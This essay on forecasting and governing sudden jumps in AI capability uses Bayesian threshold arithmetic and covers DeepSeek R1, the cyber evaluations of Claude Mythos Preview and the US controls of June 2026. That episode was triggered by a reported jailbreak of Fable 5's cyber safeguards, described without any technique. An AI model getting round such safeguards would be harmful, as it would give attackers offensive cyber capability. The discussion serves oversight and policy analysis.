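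Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* finds that only one person in its sample moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were all reacting to the same news, so this doesn't prove bias. The movement test could be more informative if the AI Futures Project had repeatedly given its probability for one fixed milestone by one fixed date, but the project has changed its milestones several times.

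### DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history at the time. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price. It had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost only $5.6 million. Investors feared that if good models were so cheap to train, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

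R1 showed that a rival could catch up quickly, but it did not advance the frontier. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months earlier. The cost figure also covered less than many headlines implied. It left out research, earlier experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's cost was roughly on trend. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and estimated that the cost of a given level of capability fell about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million and Anthropic trained it nine months earlier, an equally good model would have cost about $11 million on that trend. DeepSeek's figure was half that, for a model that Amodei considered weaker than Sonnet on some important tasks. Amodei ran a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, which could have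 biased his cost estimates but not the arithmetic.

Suppose Nvidia would be worth half as much if demand for chips collapsed, and investors had put the chance of this at 10%. A 17% fall in the share price then implies that they raised the chance to 42%. That would be justified only if the news was 6.6 times as likely when demand was about to collapse as when it was not (a diagnosticity of 6.6). But costs had been falling fast throughout the boom, so cheaper models were likely either way. On these assumptions, the market overreacted.

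The timing weakly supports that reading. The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, and the main change over the weekend was the surge in popularity of DeepSeek's app. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day. Some investors may still have had sound reasons to sell, such as the strength of Chinese competition or the risk of new export rules.

The movement test can't settle the matter, because a share price is an expected value. Option prices are more useful because they imply probabilities. Using about 20 years of S&P 500 options data, Augenblick and colleagues found that these probabilities moved too much when expiry was months away, but not in the last two weeks. They interpret this as overreaction to weak news, as in their card experiment. News about chip demand several years ahead is probably similarly weak, although an index of 500 companies is only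 a rough guide to one of them.

Demand for chips kept growing. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $68.1 billion a year later. If the cost of using AI falls by three-quarters, total spending rises as long as people use more than four times as much. The fear of a collapse was wrong, but the weak evidence for it is a better reason than the later sales to call it excessive.

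### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

General measures showed a smaller jump. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's capability index. Its 80% time horizon was about twice the earlier record, an increase that would take four months at the pace Kokotajlo had assumed a week before the announcement. Both results fit a one-time gain of a few months' progress and give little evidence of a lasting change in pace.

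Cyber ability had also been rising quickly before April. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, well above the forecast. That left too little room to measure another large improvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a harder exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With a larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

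Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in three of ten attempts. Counting only complete attacks makes it look as if a new ability suddenly appeared, for the same reason that exact-match scoring does. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, averages of 16 and 22 steps would mean success rates of about 95% and 98% per step, and the chance of finishing would rise from about 21% to 46%. These figures are only rough because the real steps aren't equally hard.

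The threshold still mattered because an attacker benefits most from an attack that succeeds. But the exercise had no active defenders, so the result couldn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

The metric doesn't fully explain the jump. Before Mythos Preview appeared, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling in a little under five months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above the faster trend. GPT-5.5 finished the same exercise in two of ten attempts later that month. Because a second developer reached the same level within weeks, a lucky training run or a peculiarity of Anthropic's model is a less likely explanation.

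In April, an observer could therefore reasonably have concluded that cyber ability had jumped ahead of its trend, but not that it would keep growing at the new pace. Later results made a lasting change more likely. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, models had gone from first beating a small, weakly defended network to beating a hardened one in eight months, which makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview was a temporary spike.

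## When governments should act on an uncertain jump

Governments often have to respond to an apparent jump in AI capabilities before anyone can tell whether it is real. The right response depends on how likely the jump is to be real and on how much harm overreacting or underreacting would do, so a government can be right to act even when it thinks the jump is probably not real.

### The probability that justifies acting

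Suppose officials are considering a measure, such as delaying a model's release. If nothing has changed, the measure is needless and costs A. If the change is real and they do nothing, they lose B more than they would have lost by acting. With p as the probability of a change, acting risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing risks p × B. Acting is therefore better when

p > A / (A + B)

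With A = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%. The startling score in the earlier example justifies acting, because it raised the probability of a change from 5% to 17%. Starting from 5%, a diagnosticity of 2.1 is enough to reach the threshold.

The formula assumes that the measure works. Suppose the measure costs 1 unit and the change would do 10 units of harm. If the measure prevents all the harm, B is 9 and the threshold is 10%. If it prevents half, the threshold rises to 20%. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold is 100%, and the measure breaks even only if the change is certain.

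The formula is also easy to abuse, because anyone who names a large enough loss can justify almost any measure. If B is 99 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 1%. Officials therefore have to estimate the losses as carefully as the probability, including any harm the measure itself does to security, such as by taking a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks.

### Waiting, reversing and preparing

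Officials can often wait for more evidence, or act now and reverse the measure later. In this invented example, A is 1, B is 9 and the probability that the change is real is 20%. A test that will be ready in a month comes out positive 80% of the time if the change is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise the probability to 50% and a negative one would lower it to 6%. The table shows the expected loss under each policy.

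| Policy | 10% of the harm would come during the month | 30% of the harm would come during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Act now and never reconsider | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wait, and act if the test is positive | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Act now, and stop if the test is negative (stopping saves 90% of the cost) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| The same, but stopping saves only half the cost | 0.80 | 0.73 |

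Acting provisionally does the least damage if officials can reverse most of the effects. If they can't, waiting is better only if little harm would occur in the meantime.

Many measures also take time to start. If a measure takes 18 months to take effect and the chance of a change is 1% a month, there is a 17% chance that the change will come first, even if officials begin today. They can reduce this risk by preparing before they decide to act. Hiring evaluators and building tests costs much less than restricting models, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability of a change.

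### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, published in February 2026, says that AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition, from 2025, said that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce some risks.

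Epidemics provide some of the best evidence that delay can be harmful, because infections, like AI capabilities, can grow exponentially. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) compared 17 American cities during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In cities that introduced several measures early, such as closing schools and churches, peak death rates were about half those of cities that didn't. The cities also differed in other ways, so the measures may not explain the whole gap.

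The argument against early rules is that they are hard to undo. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that government licensing of AI could become a lasting barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. It prefers standards that develop from practice, which it concedes are slower and messier but expects to adapt better. There is evidence that regulation can keep newcomers out. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Repealing the law wouldn't make up for the apps that developers never built. But the estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy, and slow standards are a poor safeguard if capabilities can change within months.

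Monetary policy offers a theory of when to hold back. In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who knows the size of a problem, G, but not how strongly a policy will affect it. If one unit of the policy has an average effect of b, with variance v, the best dose is

bG / (b² + v)

If b is 1 and v is 0, the policymaker should correct the whole problem. If b is still 1 but v is also 1, so that the uncertainty is as large as the effect, they should aim to correct only half. This supports limited action when nobody knows how well a measure works. But Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank that is unsure how long inflation will persist should sometimes respond more strongly than one that knows. A possible jump in AI raises both kinds of uncertainty, so the theory doesn't favour caution in general.

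### The American measures of June 2026

The US government had to make such a choice in June 2026. It had first planned a voluntary system, and in late May the White House postponed an order nearly identical to the one President Donald Trump signed on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days' access to new models, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave it up to 30 days' access before a developer releases a "covered frontier model" to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models this covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Officials had 60 days to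 set up the system. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a week later, before the system existed. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and received no objection.

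On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on what prompted the warning. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

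The next day, officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. They spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the bypass was narrow and less dangerous than one that disabled all the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that night. An official quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, called the controls "a last resort".

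Officials were worried about more than the jailbreak. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the response to Mythos largely because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

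On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had changed the safeguards, not the underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments and reserved the right to require a licence again, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's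 Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

### Judging the belief and the decision

Officials had good reason to think the underlying model could be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview in April had already suggested that cyber ability had jumped ahead of its trend. But Amazon's report concerned whether the public could reach the model's most dangerous abilities through Fable 5, and was not evidence of a further jump.

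The report from Amazon's researchers was weak evidence that the safeguards had a serious hole. When Anthropic tested weaker models, many of them found the same software flaws, and every one, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one demonstration of an attack. Suppose the researchers had a 95% chance of finding such a bypass if the safeguards had a serious hole, and a 70% chance if they had only minor gaps. The report's diagnosticity, which is the ratio of those two chances, would be about 1.4, and it should have raised a 10% belief in a serious hole to about 13%.

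Officials didn't have Anthropic's full results on 12 June, and Amodei had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same. They could have checked this by giving a few of those models the same task. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. If officials concluded from this report alone that Fable 5 had put Mythos-level abilities in public hands, they overreacted.

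Evidence that remains secret could change that judgement. The government has not published the NSA's review or its grounds for suspecting Chinese access. The calls from other companies would strengthen the case if those companies had found separate bypasses, but not if they were passing on Amazon's findings.

Temporarily withdrawing Fable 5 could have been right even if officials had updated correctly. If the probability of a serious hole is 13%, a withdrawal is worthwhile when missing the hole would do more than about seven times as much harm as a needless pause. A major attack on the banking system could easily do that much more harm than a few days without a new model. Anthropic had also refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

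The order itself is harder to defend. It covered Mythos 5, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was not new evidence about a model that lacked most of those safeguards. Including Mythos 5 took a defensive tool away from trusted organisations. Suspected Chinese access would be a better reason to restrict it, but the government had a narrower remedy. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that a few weeks earlier the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request.

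Officials also lacked a workable standard for ending the controls. They reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, and eventually accepted a filter that stopped one technique nearly every time. If all models have narrow jailbreaks, finding one is little evidence that a particular model is unusually dangerous. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

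Some critics doubt that officials were especially alarmed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied this. If Transformer is right, the order was a misuse of power and not necessarily an overreaction to evidence.

The models returned after less than three weeks, so the direct harm was partly reversible, but the episode had longer-lasting effects. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the government's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary order had become an involuntary approval system. That system's legal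 basis is doubtful. Just Security argues that the administration can't lawfully create a permit system without statutory authority, and a legal expert told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found in October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

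### Compute thresholds and capability triggers

Lawmakers can avoid improvising by deciding in advance which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

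A training compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate compute before they start, and nobody has to agree on what a test score means. But it can miss a jump that comes from a better method. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 reasoning model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a difficult mathematics contest. Training compute also excludes the computation a model does while answering, which produces some of reasoning models' gains.

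If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will take only about 10²⁴ two years later. A compute threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would cover the first model but miss the equally capable later one. It would also cover more harmless models as ordinary training runs got larger.

A capability trigger, like the one in Trump's order, addresses the danger more directly but depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose the trigger is set at 100 points and the test has a standard error of 3. A model with a true ability of 103 has a 16% chance of scoring below it. Lowering the trigger to 97 cuts this chance to about 2%, but a model with a true ability of 97 then has an even chance of setting it off. The lower trigger makes more sense if the consequence is a few weeks of further testing than if it is a ban.

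The NSA's tests are classified, which makes it harder for developers to train for them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. On 12 June officials had no finished test to apply. One official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos, which was already in use, would have to go through the administration.

The two kinds of rule work better together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. The EU's law partly works this way. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

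The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a limit directly targets a change in slope, but growth is harder to measure than a level of ability because estimating it takes several models. METR's figures for Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, so if growth had been capped at twice the old rate, the company could have been well under the cap or well over it. A one-off jump could also look like a breach.

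Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow 32-fold in that time. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about sixfold. Legislators would choose rules for models far more capable than any they could test when they voted, which is a reason to let regulators adjust the details later.

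### Rules that limit both kinds of mistake

Governments could increase restrictions in stages as evidence accumulates. If B is 9, a measure with a downside of 0.1 is worth taking when the probability is above about 1%, one with a downside of 1 above 10%, and one with a downside of 9 above 50%. Measures with small downsides usually prevent less harm, so their real thresholds are somewhat higher. A government could start by requiring further tests, then limit access to trusted organisations, and withdraw a model only if the evidence became strong.

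The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows what can go wrong when a government skips stages. After an outbreak at an army base, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that experts thought possible but not certain. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, after some developed a rare nerve disorder. The pandemic never came. In their official review, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not preparing to change their minds. The government could have made and stored the vaccine while waiting to see whether the virus spread. This is a single case, but it shows how a government can prepare for an unlikely event without committing to the full response.

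An expiry date forces officials to justify a measure again, though it doesn't guarantee they will end it. Congress repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. But when some expired in 2015, Congress restored them only with changes that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A 14-day order restricting a model, renewable only with published reasons, would have suited the weak evidence of June 2026 better than an order without a published end date.

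Independent measurement has stronger support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors for a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluations are harder to verify than factory emissions, but evaluators who depend on a developer for money or access face a similar conflict of interest. A government that has publicly accused a company isn't disinterested either, so its tests also need outside checks.

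Setting a threshold before seeing the result makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the conclusion. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. Anthropic's policy on accelerated research also sets its threshold in advance, although it leaves room for judgement by allowing the company to "observe or expect" the speed-up.

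A threshold set in advance can also be wrong. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment came close to 7% within six months, but the Bank still considered the economy too weak for higher rates. Because it had promised only to reconsider, it could keep rates unchanged and replace the threshold. A capability trigger that starts an urgent review, with temporary limits while the review lasts, would also let AI regulators correct a badly chosen threshold.
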